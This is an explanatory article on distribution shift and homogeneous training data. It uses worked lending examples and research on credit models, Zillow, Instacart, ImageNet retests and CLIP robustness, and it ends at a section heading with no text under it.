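# Distribution shift and homogeneous training data: how AI systems built in benign conditions behave when the world changes

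## How a model trained in calm conditions goes wrong when conditions change

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train a machine-learning model and the data it receives in use. Such differences are common because organisations train models on past records and then use the models for months or years. A bank may fit a model of loan defaults to loans it made during an economic expansion and still be using it when a recession begins. The model continues to produce predictions in the same format, and nothing in them shows that conditions no longer match the training data.

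A related problem is homogeneous training data, which exists before anything changes. Training data is homogeneous when a condition that matters hardly varies in it, so no method can learn that condition's effect. Records from benign conditions, meaning periods or settings in which bad outcomes are rare and the surroundings are stable, are often homogeneous. Lending illustrates both problems well because defaults are easy to count and economic conditions change every few years.

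### Training and testing on the same past

A predictive model of this kind learns from examples that pair some inputs, X, with an outcome, Y. For a lender, X might be a borrower's income and type of employment, and Y whether the borrower later defaulted. Training starts with a formula that contains adjustable numbers. The training program computes a prediction for every past borrower, compares it with what happened, and changes the numbers to reduce the average error. This is ordinary training, which researchers call empirical risk minimisation. Because it minimises an average, a condition that accounts for 1% of the records has roughly 1% of the influence, and a model can do badly in a rare bad quarter with very little effect on its average error.

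A flexible enough formula can achieve a low error on the training pairs simply by memorising them, so developers hold back a random portion of the records, perhaps a fifth, and measure the error there. This guards well against memorisation, but the held-out loans come from the same years and the same economy as the training loans, so a good result means only that the model would do well on more loans from that pool. A lender who treats this result as a forecast of next year's performance has to assume that next year's borrowers will come from the same pool too. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) describes this as the field's common assumption and observes that real applications often violate it. In *Projection and Projectability*, the philosopher David Corfield connects the difficulty to the much older problem of induction, asking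 what entitles anyone to project a correlation to other times and places.

Testing a model on the most recent year of data is stricter than testing it on a random sample, but it helps only to the extent that the year was unusual.

### Covariate shift, label shift and relationship shift

Three quantities are enough to describe what can change. P(X) is the mix of inputs, for instance the share of borrowers who are self-employed. P(Y) is the overall rate of an outcome, such as the default rate across the whole loan book. P(Y given X) is the rate among cases with particular inputs, such as the default rate among the self-employed, and it is the quantity the model estimates. The full distribution of inputs and outcomes together splits in two ways:

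P(X, Y) = P(Y given X) × P(X) = P(X given Y) × P(Y)

*Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of software that estimates what students know, uses this identity to sort shifts by the part that changes:

- Covariate shift is a change in P(X) while P(Y given X) stays the same.
- Label shift is a change in P(Y) while P(X given Y) stays the same.
- Relationship shift is a change in P(Y given X). The technical literature calls it concept shift or concept drift, and the strict definition also holds P(X) fixed.

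Label shift is most plausible when the outcome causes the inputs. In a flu epidemic, more patients have flu, but their symptoms are the same as those of earlier flu patients. Economists know relationship shift from the Lucas critique, the argument that people change their behaviour when policy changes, so past relationships stop holding.

Authors do not use these terms consistently. Moreno-Torres and colleagues collected published definitions of covariate shift and found one that described a change in P(Y given X), which the others hold fixed. They ranked relationship shift as the hardest kind that researchers had tackled. In 2012, they considered it impossible to solve cases where P(X) and P(Y given X) change together. This is a problem for lenders because a recession usually changes both who applies for loans and how often a given type of applicant defaults.

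### One lender, three changes

A hypothetical lender has 10,000 borrowers. The 8,000 salaried borrowers default at a rate of 2% (160 defaults) and the 2,000 self-employed borrowers at 10% (200 defaults), so the overall default rate is 3.6%. The lender's model uses only employment type and has learned both rates exactly, so it predicts 2% for salaried borrowers and 10% for self-employed borrowers.

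We can judge such a model by its ranking accuracy and, separately, by its calibration. Ranking accuracy is how well the model orders cases from low to high risk. The usual measure is the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen defaulter has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid, with ties counting as half. Random ordering scores 0.5 and perfect ordering scores 1. Calibration is whether predicted probabilities match actual rates. If a model is well calibrated, about 10 in every 100 borrowers given a 10% risk of default will default.

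The table shows what happens to the unchanged model under three changes in conditions. In each pair of figures, the first is for salaried borrowers and the second is for self-employed borrowers.

| Case | Borrowers | Actual default rates | Overall default rate | Model's average prediction | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training period | 8,000 / 2,000 | 2% / 10% | 3.6% | 3.6% | 0.68 |
| (a) Mix changes | 5,000 / 5,000 | 2% / 10% | 6.0% | 6.0% | 0.68 |
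| (b) Both rates double | 8,000 / 2,000 | 4% / 20% | 7.2% | 3.6% | 0.69 |
| (c) Order reverses | 8,000 / 2,000 | 12% / 8% | 11.2% | 3.6% | 0.47 |

Case (a) is a covariate shift. The lender has more defaults because a larger share of its customers are risky, but the prediction for each group is still right, and the model's average prediction rises to 6.0% along with the real rate. This depends on the model having learned both groups properly. If the training data had contained only 20 self-employed borrowers, there would have been about a one-in-eight chance that none of them defaulted. In that case, the model's estimate for the group would have been badly wrong, and after the move to half and half it would have applied to half the loans.

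In case (b) the link itself has changed, so this is a relationship shift, though a mild one. The self-employed are still the riskier group, so the ranking still holds. Calibration fails because every prediction is half what it should be, and a lender that sets its interest rates from those predictions undercharges everybody. The lender can fix this fairly easily once it knows the new overall default rate. Multiplying everyone's odds of default by one factor, chosen so that the average prediction is 7.2%, gives 4.2% for the salaried and 19.2% for the self-employed, close to the true rates of 4% and 20%.

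Case (b) is also close to a label shift. If the overall default rate doubled while defaulters and repayers each kept their old profile, the group default rates would be 4.1% and 18.8%. Lenders often use a cruder adjustment, multiplying every probability by the same number. This fits case (b) exactly but cannot be right in general, since doubling a 60% probability gives 120%. In *The art of probability-of-default curve calibration*, Tasche (2012) tested several such adjustments on published rating and default statistics and found that simple multiplication was theoretically questionable and that a method based on likelihood ratios performed better.

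Case (c) is a relationship shift, which adjusting the overall level of the predictions cannot fix. It might happen when large employers lay off staff while plumbers and electricians keep their customers. The AUC falls below 0.5, so the model ranks borrowers worse than chance. A lender that refuses anyone with a predicted risk above 5% now accepts salaried applicants, who default at 12%, and rejects self-employed applicants, who default at 8%. The repair from case (b) raises the average prediction to the correct 11.2%, but the predictions become 6.9% for the salaried and 28.6% for the self-employed. The prediction for the self-employed is now much further from their true rate than the original 10%.

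The overall default rate rises in all three cases, so a lender watching only that number could not tell whether to leave the model alone, adjust the level of its predictions or stop using it.

### Stable rankings and wrong probabilities in real loans

Loans from LendingClub, a US online lender, provide a real counterpart to case (b). In *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*, Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues (2026) trained three types of model on about 135,000 loans from 2013 and applied them to about 293,000 loans from 2016. The default rate rose from 15.6% to 23.3%. The AUC did not fall for any of the three models, although it was modest to begin with, at 0.61 to 0.65. But the predicted probabilities missed the actual rates by 7 to 8 percentage points on average. A single adjustment to the overall level of the predictions removed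 64% to 93% of that error. The researchers calculated this adjustment from the 2016 outcomes, which a lender would not yet have had when making those loans.

Shoeibi and colleagues could not establish why the default rate rose. The public file keeps only loans that had reached a final status by an unstated date, so part of the rise may reflect which loans had finished. They also could not rule out a modest change in the link between inputs and outcomes. When they added artificial changes of that kind to the data, their checks responded clearly only to the largest.

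The FICO score, the main American credit score, is designed to rank borrowers by risk on a scale from 300 to 850, without attaching a fixed default probability to any score. In *Credit Scoring and Loan Default*, Bhardwaj and Sengupta (2015) examined more than seven million subprime mortgages from 2000 to 2006, when later loans defaulted far more often. After adjusting for other loan features, local unemployment and house prices, they found that the score still ranked borrowers about as well as before. Without those adjustments, the ranking weakened among borrowers with low scores, because lenders had increasingly let a higher score make up for a small deposit or thin paperwork. Part of the score's apparent decline therefore came from how lenders used it.

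### What unvarying data leaves out

In the lender's three cases, the training data was adequate for the conditions it came from, but those conditions later changed. Homogeneous data has a gap from the start. Suppose the lender adds the unemployment rate to its inputs, but unemployment stayed between 3.5% and 4.5% throughout the period of its records. If unemployment then reaches 10%, the model has to predict a default rate without any examples from comparable conditions.

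The default rate can be modeled as a straight line, 3.6% + b × (unemployment − 4%), where b is the effect of one extra point of unemployment. If unemployment had been exactly 4% in every month, the term in brackets would always be zero and any value of b would fit the records equally well. Ten million more loans from the same months would not help. With a little variation in unemployment, b can be estimated, but only roughly. Unemployment is the same for all borrowers in a given month, so five years of lending provide only 60 readings of it, however many loans there are. If the best estimate of b is 0.4 and anything from 0.1 to 0.7 is plausible, these values change the prediction by at most 0.15 percentage points inside the observed range, which ordinary monthly noise would hide. At 10% unemployment, they give default rates from 4.2% to 7.8%.

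Even that spread depends on the line staying straight. A decision tree, another common type of model, divides the training data into cells by a series of cut-offs and predicts the average outcome in each cell. If the data follow the line with b at 0.4, a tree with one cut-off at 4% unemployment predicts 3.5% below the cut-off and 3.7% above it. At 10% unemployment the tree still predicts 3.7%, while the straight line gives 6.0%. Logistic regression, the traditional form for credit scoring, curves slightly upward and gives about 6.9%. In an instance of what researchers call underspecification, all three agree to about a tenth of a percentage point within the lender's data, and their differences at 10% come entirely from the form of the model.

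Tree-based models are well known to give flat predictions outside the range of their training data. *Modeling Shipping Emissions* (2026) explains that every observation beyond that range falls in the tree's outermost cell and so receives the value learned at the edge of the data. Models that extend a straight line do not always solve this. *Stochastic Threshold Model Trees* (2020) explains that linear models continue a trend beyond the data but lose accuracy inside it when the true relationship is curved, while flexible models tend to fit well inside the data but fail to continue the trend. In simulations for *Progression* (2024), a method that extended the local trend in a straight line improved on the flat forecasts of a random forest, which averages many trees, but it also went wrong where the true relationship was quadratic or cubic.

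Economists face the same gap when they estimate how demand responds to price. *Discrete Choice Analysis with Machine Learning Capabilities* (2021) points out that observed prices typically vary too little, so any forecast for a price outside the historical range depends on an assumption such as linearity. King and Zeng (2006) proved more generally in *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals* that the further conclusions lie from the data, the more they depend on the choice of model. They warned that such conclusions can rest on "speculation hidden in convenient modeling assumptions", even when the model fits its data well.

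A lender's decisions can make its data even more uniform. The lender observes repayment only for applicants it approved, so its repayment data includes few or none of the people its previous model rejected.

Tan (2026), in *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring*, used real mortgages to study training data that lacks variation. The training loans, from the US mortgage company Fannie Mae, dated from 2005 or earlier and covered only rising house prices and unemployment between 4.4% and 5.6%. The test loans dated from 2007 to 2009, when unemployment reached 10% and house prices fell by as much as 13% in a year. The share of loans that fell at least 90 days behind within Tan's two-year window rose from 1.3% for loans made in 2004 to 9.8% for loans made in 2007.

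Tan added unemployment and house-price growth as inputs to a tree-based model. This made its ranking of the crisis loans slightly worse, lowering the AUC by 0.002. Tan's explanation is that cut-offs learned in the boom extrapolate badly. When loans from all years appeared in both training and test data, the same inputs raised the AUC by about 0.017. The inputs were useful once the training data included a crisis from which the model could learn their effect.

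A different model form did better when trained only on the boom data. Tan used a recurrent network, which processes each loan's payment history month by month, and let the two economic series control how it weighted past trouble. This raised the AUC on the crisis loans by 0.015 to 0.021, and by 0.006 to 0.013 in a repeat on loans from Freddie Mac, Fannie Mae's counterpart. These modest gains were consistent on the Fannie Mae loans only when Tan averaged five fits of the final scoring model; of ten single fits, three did worse than the model without the network. The gains shrank when Tan trained only on loans from 2004, a year with too little economic variation for the network to learn from. Tan could not have determined from the boom loans alone which model form would carry over to the crisis.

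A recession can count as a covariate shift or a relationship shift, depending partly on what the lender recorded. If unemployment is one of the model's inputs, a rise to 10% is a covariate shift, because P(X) moves into a range with no training cases. If the lender left unemployment out, the same recession appears as a relationship shift, because borrowers with the same recorded details default more often than before.

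Researchers and practitioners disagree about how serious the problem is and what protects against it. The least worried argue that learned models handle change as well as the methods they replace, and should be judged against an older scorecard or a human forecaster. Others think the solution is more varied training data, because a model cannot learn the effect of a recession from data that contains no recessions. Some want to train the model for the worst of a stated range of conditions, accepting some loss of average accuracy. Others expect any model to go out of date, so they focus on detecting change and updating the model quickly. Still others would rely on safeguards outside the model, such as capital reserves, limits on what the model may decide, and people with the authority to overrule it.

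## The view that learned models hold up as well as the methods they replace

A lender that stops using a learned model usually has to rely on a scorecard, which adds up points for features such as income and past arrears, or on a loan officer's judgement. Both also depend on the past. Statisticians fit a scorecard's points to old repayment records, and a loan officer who started work after the last recession has never seen borrowers go through one. People who hold the least worried view therefore accept that a learned model will get worse in a shock, but care about whether it does worse than whatever the lender would have used instead.

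The choice between two models after a shift depends on how well each performs then, not on how much its performance dropped. Suppose the hypothetical lender has a learned model with an AUC of 0.75 and an old scorecard with an AUC of 0.68. In a recession, these fall to 0.67 and 0.64. The learned model has lost twice as much, but it still ranks borrowers better, so the lender would be wrong to switch back. If the learned model's AUC had fallen to 0.62, the scorecard would have been the better choice.

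Learned models may also hold up better than a simple scorecard because they can pick up combinations of features that it misses. For example, heavy card use might be harmless for most borrowers but dangerous for those who must keep renewing short-term loans. If such patterns matter more under stress, a flexible model's performance relative to a simple one should improve in a crisis, but it should worsen if many of the patterns held only during the training period.

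### A Chinese lender in the credit squeeze of 2017

*How do machine learning and non-traditional data affect credit scoring?* (Gambacorta, Huang and colleagues, 2019) compares learned models with the methods they replace, using about 344,000 personal loans that an unnamed Chinese fintech company made between May and September 2017. It follows repayments until October 2018. On 17 November 2017, China's central bank issued draft rules to restrict shadow banking, which is lending outside the regular banking system. The largely unexpected rules cut online lenders' funding, and many risky borrowers could no longer renew their loans. The company's default rate had risen by 3 percentage points by the end of December and took about a year to return to its earlier level.

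The company calculated its credit score with a decision-tree method and 20 variables, chosen from about 300. Thirteen covered the borrower's bank and card history. The other seven came mostly from phone use and Taobao, an online marketplace. The researchers compared the score with two logistic regressions, one using the 13 traditional variables and the other using all 20.

| Model | AUC, all loans | Median predicted risk of defaulters, October–November 2017 | Change in December–January |
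|---|---|---|---|
| Company's score | 0.639 | 25.5% | −0.2 points (not significant) |
| Regression, 20 variables | 0.607 | 24.5% | −0.6 points |
| Regression, 13 variables | 0.594 | 24.0% | −0.4 points |

Before the shock, the machine-learning score and the 20-variable regression ranked borrowers about equally well. Afterwards all three models ranked them less accurately, but the score remained the most accurate and its lead over the 20-variable regression grew. Since those two used the same variables, Gambacorta and colleagues suggest that the machine-learning method better captured non-linear relationships under stress.

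The last two columns of the table cover only borrowers who defaulted. After the shock, the regressions gave defaulters slightly lower predicted risks than before, and the researchers conclude that these models had become too optimistic. The changes are statistically significant but very small. They do not show whether the models were well calibrated, and calibration is where the LendingClub models failed.

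The test put the company's score at a disadvantage in two ways. The company used the score to approve loans, so the applicants with the worst scores are missing from the data, which makes the score look less useful than it was. The researchers also fitted both regressions to the same loans they used to compare the models, including repayment outcomes from after the shock, whereas the company had calculated its score in advance. As a check, the researchers fitted the regressions instead to 10,000 of the company's customers from 2015 and 2016. The score was then ahead even in normal times, and its lead again widened after the shock.

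In other ways the test favoured the score. The company had more training data than the researchers used for the regressions, and it had picked the 20 variables to suit its own method. The researchers add that the company's staff may have drawn on their own experience when setting up the model, so the score's performance may not be due to the algorithm alone.

The bigger limitation is that the data cover only one company, five months of lending and one policy shock. All the loans started within those five months, so they were older after the shock than before it, and their age may explain some of the drop in ranking accuracy. The shock was also a funding squeeze, which mainly hurts people who depend on renewing their debts, whereas a recession can take away the income of borrowers who looked safe. The score's advantage was smaller among borrowers with long bank histories, the typical customers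 of an established bank.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) reached a similar conclusion in *Fintech Credit Risk Assessment for SMEs*, using 1.8 million loans to small Chinese firms by the online bank MYbank. Machine learning with the bank's own data predicted defaults better than a scorecard with traditional financial data, in normal times and during a policy shock. This support is only partly independent, because the two studies share two authors and the team on this study included a senior researcher from Ant Group, MYbank's parent company.

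### Replacing human credit ratings

There is less evidence on how learned models compare with human judgement. In *The Transformative Role of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data in Banking* (2025), Chen, Guo and colleagues studied a large Chinese state-owned bank that replaced its staff's credit ratings with a statistical model in July 2019. In October 2020, the bank added neural networks and much more data, including tax invoices and online transactions. Using records of more than 4.5 million loans from 2015 to 2023, they found that the default rate on loans to small firms, about which the bank had known little, fell by 2.7 percentage points relative to large firms, a reduction of almost 30%.

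The pandemic began between the two changes, so the bank was using the new methods during a severe shock. But the researchers measured the overall effect of adopting them, and did not test whether staff would have predicted pandemic defaults better or worse. Government help for small firms could also have reduced their defaults, but Chen and colleagues compared regions to check and concluded that such policies did not explain the result. The bank's first replacement for its staff was a logistic regression, which other studies treat as the traditional method.

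### Predicting investors' trades in the 2020 crash

Financial regulators want to know which assets investors will be forced to sell in a crisis, because heavy selling can push down prices and force further sales. In *Financial Regulation and AI*, Clayton and Coppola (2025) built a neural network to predict such trades from records of institutional investors' holdings. The network represents each investor and each asset as a list of numbers. It updates an investor's numbers using the assets that investor holds, and an asset's numbers using the investors who hold it. After three rounds of updates, it predicts how each investor will change each holding over the next quarter.

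The prediction target is

(investor's percentage change in the holding − average change for that asset) ÷ standard deviation of changes for that asset

If every investor cuts its holding of a bond by 20%, the average change is also −20%, so the numerator is zero for all of them. The model therefore predicts which investors will sell more than others and does not predict a general sell-off.

Clayton and Coppola's records began in 2005, and they trained only on data through the third quarter of 2019. In quarters outside the training set, the correlation between predicted and actual trades was just under 0.30, almost the same as in the training quarters. They found that accuracy also held up in periods of market stress, including the 2020 crash. A correlation of 0.30 means that the predictions account for only about 9% of the variation in trades, though that could still help a regulator decide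 where to look first.

This is good evidence that a learned model can keep working in a crash after its training data ended. It is weaker evidence about models trained only in benign conditions, because this model's training data, from 2005 to 2019, included the 2008 financial crisis. The model also received up-to-date holdings every quarter, and its target left out the market-wide movement that makes a crash unusual. Clayton and Coppola used the error on the validation quarters, which appear to include those of 2020, to decide when to stop training, so the crash may have slightly influenced the model.

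The 2025 paper did not test an older method alongside the network, but the later version did. In that version, *The Optimal Use of AI in Financial Regulation*, Clayton and Coppola (2026) found that the model predicted trades substantially better than existing approaches, including in crises. During stress, it also explained more than ten times as much of the variation in returns between assets as traditional approaches did.

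These results come from a period when regulators were not acting on the model's predictions. If regulators did act on them, investors might change what they hold, which is the problem the Lucas critique describes. In *AI could spot the next financial crisis*, an article from SIEPR, a Stanford economics institute, Coppola warns that investors could move risk to parts of the financial system that regulators see less clearly, and says the approach "needs a lot more R&D".

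### Evidence that flexible models lose their advantage

In *How Magic a Bullet Is Machine Learning for Credit Analysis?*, Wang and Perkins got a much less favourable result. They used data from the largest fintech lender of personal loans to compare logistic regression with random forests and gradient boosting, two methods that combine many decision trees. The tree-based methods did better on loans made at about the same time as the training loans, but their advantage shrank on loans made in later months, and logistic regression eventually did better.

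Extra data did not reliably help either. In many periods, the advantage of the tree-based methods peaked at about one to a few thousand training loans and then declined. Wang and Perkins think drift is the likely reason, since a complex model that fits one period closely can make larger errors in later ones. They advise caution about using these methods over a business cycle. They also found the tree-based methods improved the ranking of loans more than the accuracy of the predicted probabilities.

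The data may explain the difference from the Chinese result. Wang and Perkins had only standard credit variables, and they acknowledge that richer or more recent information might have helped the learned models more. Still, their finding makes it hard to claim that flexible models generally improve relative to simple ones when conditions change. Tan's mortgage study is also evidence against that claim, because including unemployment and house prices made a tree-based model trained in a boom slightly worse at ranking crisis loans. Bhardwaj and Sengupta's results for the FICO score suggest that simple scores can be hard to beat.

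### What happened at banks during Covid

In August 2020, the Bank of England surveyed 26 banks, 17 British and nine foreign, which together held about 88% of UK bank assets. Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew (2020), in *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science*, report that about 35% of the banks said the pandemic had hurt the performance of their machine-learning models. Half said machine learning and data science had become more important to their future operations, and none said less important. About a third had increased their number of applications, but only 16% had increased funding for existing ones, and a similar share had cut it. About 35% said the pandemic had made them more willing to accept the risks of machine-learning projects.

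The survey shows that the problem was common, but not whether older models did any better, because the Bank asked only about machine learning and data science. Bholat and colleagues mention that traditional models also needed recalibrating. The Bank of England's *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* (2021) points out that the answers classify the deterioration only as small or large and do not show how much it mattered financially. August 2020 was also early for judging predictions of default, since many borrowers were still on payment holidays and the government was guaranteeing emergency business loans.

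Gambacorta, Sabatini and Schiaffi (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and relationship lending*, studied lending in the same crisis, using data on 124 Italian banks and about 171,000 firms in 2019 and 2020. Nine of the banks used AI in credit scoring at the start of the period and 14 did by the end. At banks without AI, firms that had been customers for longer received more credit and lower interest rates during the pandemic than newer customers did. Long-standing customers of banks with AI had no such advantage, but in normal times these banks had also charged them a smaller premium than other banks did.

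The researchers measured how much banks lent and at what price, but not how well they predicted defaults. Their findings may mean that a loan officer who has known a firm for years understands things about it that a scoring model does not, and that this matters most in a crisis. But a bank that gives an old customer extra credit may be recognising a sound business or keeping a failing one alive. The researchers also cite Branzoli and colleagues, who found that Italian banks with more technology increased their lending to firms more than other banks did during the pandemic.

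### Instacart and Zillow

Instacart, a US grocery delivery company, uses a model to predict whether a product will be on the shelf when a shopper arrives. Fortune reported in June 2020 that the model's accuracy had fallen from 93% to 61% when panic buying began that March. The model failed because of a relationship shift: the same product, shop and time of day no longer implied the same chance of finding the item. Instacart responded by relying on a shorter stretch of recent data. But simpler methods would have struggled too. For example, a rule that everything is always in stock is right only as often as items are in stock, and in March 2020 many shelves were empty.

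The model was only part of the problem at Zillow, a US property website. Zillow bought houses, renovated them and aimed to resell them within months, using price forecasts to help set its offers. In November 2021, it announced that it would close the programme and cut about 25% of its workforce. It had reduced the recorded value of its houses by $304 million in one quarter because it had paid more than it now expected to sell them for. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, said house prices had been far less predictable than the company expected.

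Zillow's forecasts were wrong, but its managers had decided to buy thousands of houses based on them. The Wall Street Journal reported that Zillow had also raised its offers to win more purchases, and a shortage of renovation workers left it holding houses for longer. The business would have been risky even if the forecasts had been right on average, because owners are more likely to accept an offer that is too high than one that is too low. Zillow's larger rival Opendoor, which also used pricing models, kept buying through the same months. A year later, after mortgage rates had risen sharply, Opendoor lost $928 million in one quarter.

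### What a fair comparison would need

The evidence supports a limited version of the view. With rich data, a learned model kept its lead in ranking borrowers through one credit squeeze, and another predicted trades better than older methods in a market crash. None of these studies shows that learned models predict default in a recession as well as scorecards or loan officers do, and Wang and Perkins give a reason to doubt that they do when the training data is old.

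To find out, the hypothetical lender would need to train its learned model and its scorecard on records ending on the same date, well before a downturn. It would first test both with the same inputs, then again with the learned model's extra data, to separate the effect of the method from that of the data. If it updated one during the downturn, it would have to update the other on the same schedule. Loan officers would need to record a probability of default for a sample of the same applicants before seeing either model's prediction.

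The lender would also have to learn what happens to applicants whom only one method would accept, perhaps by lending to a small random sample of them. It could then use each method to select 8,000 of the same 10,000 applicants and compare the losses. It would need to check calibration separately, since two methods can select the same borrowers and still imply very different interest rates.

Even a well-run comparison would cover only one recession, and the next might affect different borrowers. Weather forecasters can compare learned models with physics-based ones on many storms a year, but lenders have detailed records from only a few recessions.

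## The view that more varied training data is the cure

People who favour more varied data focus more on what a model's training data covers than on the model's form. They think a lender should collect records from bad years as well as good ones, and add records from other regions or lenders if its own history is too short. The same reasoning applies to any condition that hardly varies in training. In the video game CoinRun, for example, agents were trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, and they still ran to the right when researchers moved it.

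The hypothetical lender's 60 calm months gave it only a rough estimate of b, the effect of one extra point of unemployment on the default rate. A single bad year would improve that estimate greatly. In a straight-line model, the uncertainty about b is

standard error of b = monthly noise ÷ √(sum of squared distances of unemployment from its average)

If unemployment was spread evenly between 3.5% and 4.5%, the sum for the 60 months is about 5. Adding 12 months at 10% unemployment raises it to about 365, which makes the estimate of b more than eight times as precise. The range of plausible default rates at 10% unemployment then narrows from 4.2–7.8% to about 5.8–6.2%. The lender would need about 365 years of calm months to get the same precision without those 12 months.

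This assumes that b will be the same in the next recession. Twelve months of data from one recession are only one example of a recession. If that recession hit builders and the next hits office staff, the lender's estimate of b, however precise, will be wrong for the next one.

### The ImageNet retest and the accuracy line

The most detailed evidence on varied data comes from image recognition, where researchers can train many models and test them all on the same pictures. For most of the 2010s, they measured progress with ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) describes a new test set of 10,000 images, built by repeating the original procedure as closely as possible. The researchers took photographs uploaded in a similar period to the same website, Flickr, and paid online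 workers to check the labels using the original instructions.

Accuracy fell by about 11 to 14 percentage points. The best model dropped from 83% to 72%, a loss equal to roughly five years of progress in the field. But the models kept almost the same order, and their results lay close to a straight line:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2%

Recht and colleagues considered three explanations for the drop. The first was chance, which could account for only about one point in a test of this size. The second was that developers had gradually tuned their models to the old test images. If so, the latest models should have gained least on the new images, but each point gained on the old test came with a gain of about 1.1 points on the new one. The third was that the new images were slightly harder. When the researchers kept only the easiest of their candidate images, accuracy returned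 almost exactly to its original level. The models had therefore lost 11 points or more to a difference that the researchers had carefully tried to avoid.

The line creates a problem for anyone trying to measure robustness, because a model can do better on shifted images simply by being better at recognising images in general. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, dealt with this by defining effective robustness:

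effective robustness = accuracy on shifted data − accuracy that the line predicts from ordinary data

A model that scores 75% on the original images should score about 63% on the new ones, according to the formula from the retest. If it scores 69% on the new ones, its effective robustness is 6 points.

Taori and colleagues tested 204 models in 213 conditions. They fitted the line to standard models trained only on ImageNet, then looked for models above it. Many of the other models used techniques meant to make them robust, for example to blur or artificial noise, but these mostly gave little or no benefit on natural shifts, such as photographs collected in a different way.

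Training on much larger and more varied datasets was the main exception, but the gains were small and uneven. One model trained on 11,000 image categories was 2.1 points above the line, and several trained on a billion Instagram images were 1.5 points above it. Of two models trained on the same 300 million images from Google, one was 1.1 points above the line and the other was 0.2 points below it. The amount of data did not seem to matter. When the researchers trained on random fractions of ImageNet, down to one thirty-second of it, accuracy fell but effective robustness on the new test set did not change.

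### CLIP and the source of its robustness

In 2021, OpenAI released CLIP, a model trained on 400 million images from the web and their accompanying text. CLIP has one network for images and another for text, and each turns its input into a list of numbers. Training adjusts both networks so that an image's numbers are closer to those of its own caption than to those of other captions. To classify a picture, CLIP compares it with short texts such as "a photo of a dog" and chooses the closest.

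Most ImageNet models lost about 12 points on the new test set, but CLIP models lost only about 6. CLIP models were also well above the line on several other natural shifts, including sketches and objects photographed from odd angles. CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways, so *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) examined five possible causes separately.

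| Possible cause | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Number of images | Earlier tests on random subsets of training data | Accuracy changed, effective robustness did not |
| Captions during training | Same 463,622 ImageNet photographs, with captions or with category labels | Both kinds of model followed the same line |
| Wording of the texts used to classify | More than 100 experiments with different wordings | No real gain in robustness |
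| Training by matching pairs | Models trained on ImageNet with related methods | Little or no effective robustness |
| Choice of images | A different image collection, with almost no use of language | Effective robustness close to CLIP's |

For the last test, Fang and colleagues used about 15 million captioned images from Flickr. They first trained a model on the images alone, then taught it the ImageNet categories using the 1.7 million images whose captions mentioned exactly one category. The model scored 35.7% on ImageNet, compared with 37.9% for a CLIP model trained on the whole collection with captions. The two models were about equally robust.

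The researchers concluded that CLIP was robust mainly because its training images were more diverse. Their experiments are good evidence that the choice of images mattered and that captions mattered only by making varied images easier to gather. But the Flickr collection differs from ImageNet in many respects, and the researchers did not change variety while holding everything else fixed.

### Variety in general, or examples of the test condition?

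A lender cannot collect data from a kind of recession that has never happened, so it matters whether CLIP learned something general from varied training data or just had sketches in that data. A sketch is a new kind of image for a model trained on ImageNet, which contains very few, but sketches are common on the web, where CLIP's training data came from.

In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) first tested whether CLIP did well on sketches because its training data contained near copies of them. They removed 8.3 million images from a set of about 200 million web images. Each removed image was closer to a test sketch than any ImageNet photograph was. A CLIP model trained on the rest scored 44.8% on the sketches, down from 50.2%. A model trained on ImageNet with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs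 would have scored about 14%, so near copies explained only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

In a follow-up, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) reported that a similarly pruned dataset still contained at least 11 million drawings, paintings and other artwork. For example, a sketch of a cat could survive the pruning if the test sketch showed a dog. The researchers instead trained a classifier to separate photographs from artwork, and used it to assemble 57 million images that were almost all photographs. They also removed stray photographs from the artwork tests.

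| Training images (57 million in each case) | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on artwork |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Photographs, with 16 million replaced by artwork | 38.6% | 42.1% |

CLIP lost more than half of its accuracy on artwork when it was trained without any. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that web-scale training creates only an illusion of robustness to unfamiliar kinds of image. This counts against the hope that a big enough dataset will prepare a model for the unknown. But adding the missing kind of example worked very well, which is encouraging for a lender that wants to add data from a recession to its records. They also found that models trained on more photographs needed fewer pieces of artwork to reach a given accuracy on artwork.

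Varied training data seems to help somewhat even when it doesn't include the test condition. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) changed the mix of styles while keeping the training set about the same size. A model trained almost entirely on photographs scored 19.5% on sketches. Adding paintings, clip art and other styles, but no sketches, raised this to 30.1%, a little under half of the gain from adding sketches of the tested objects, which raised it to 44.3%. The other styles did not help with very rough drawings made in a few seconds, which Kempf and colleagues attribute to a lack of shared features.

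They also found that partial coverage can do harm. When they added sketches of some objects and tested the model on sketches of others, accuracy was 28.1%, slightly lower than with no sketches. The model may have learned that a sketch always shows one of the objects it had seen sketched. Adding sketches of objects that were not among the possible answers avoided this problem and raised accuracy to 36.9%. Similarly, if a lender's only recession records came from one product or region, its model might confuse the effect of the recession with the peculiarities of those borrowers.

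CLIP's advantage also depends on the type of test. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) confirmed its gains on natural shifts but found that CLIP was generally no more robust than standard models on the rest of the benchmark.

### Which data to vary

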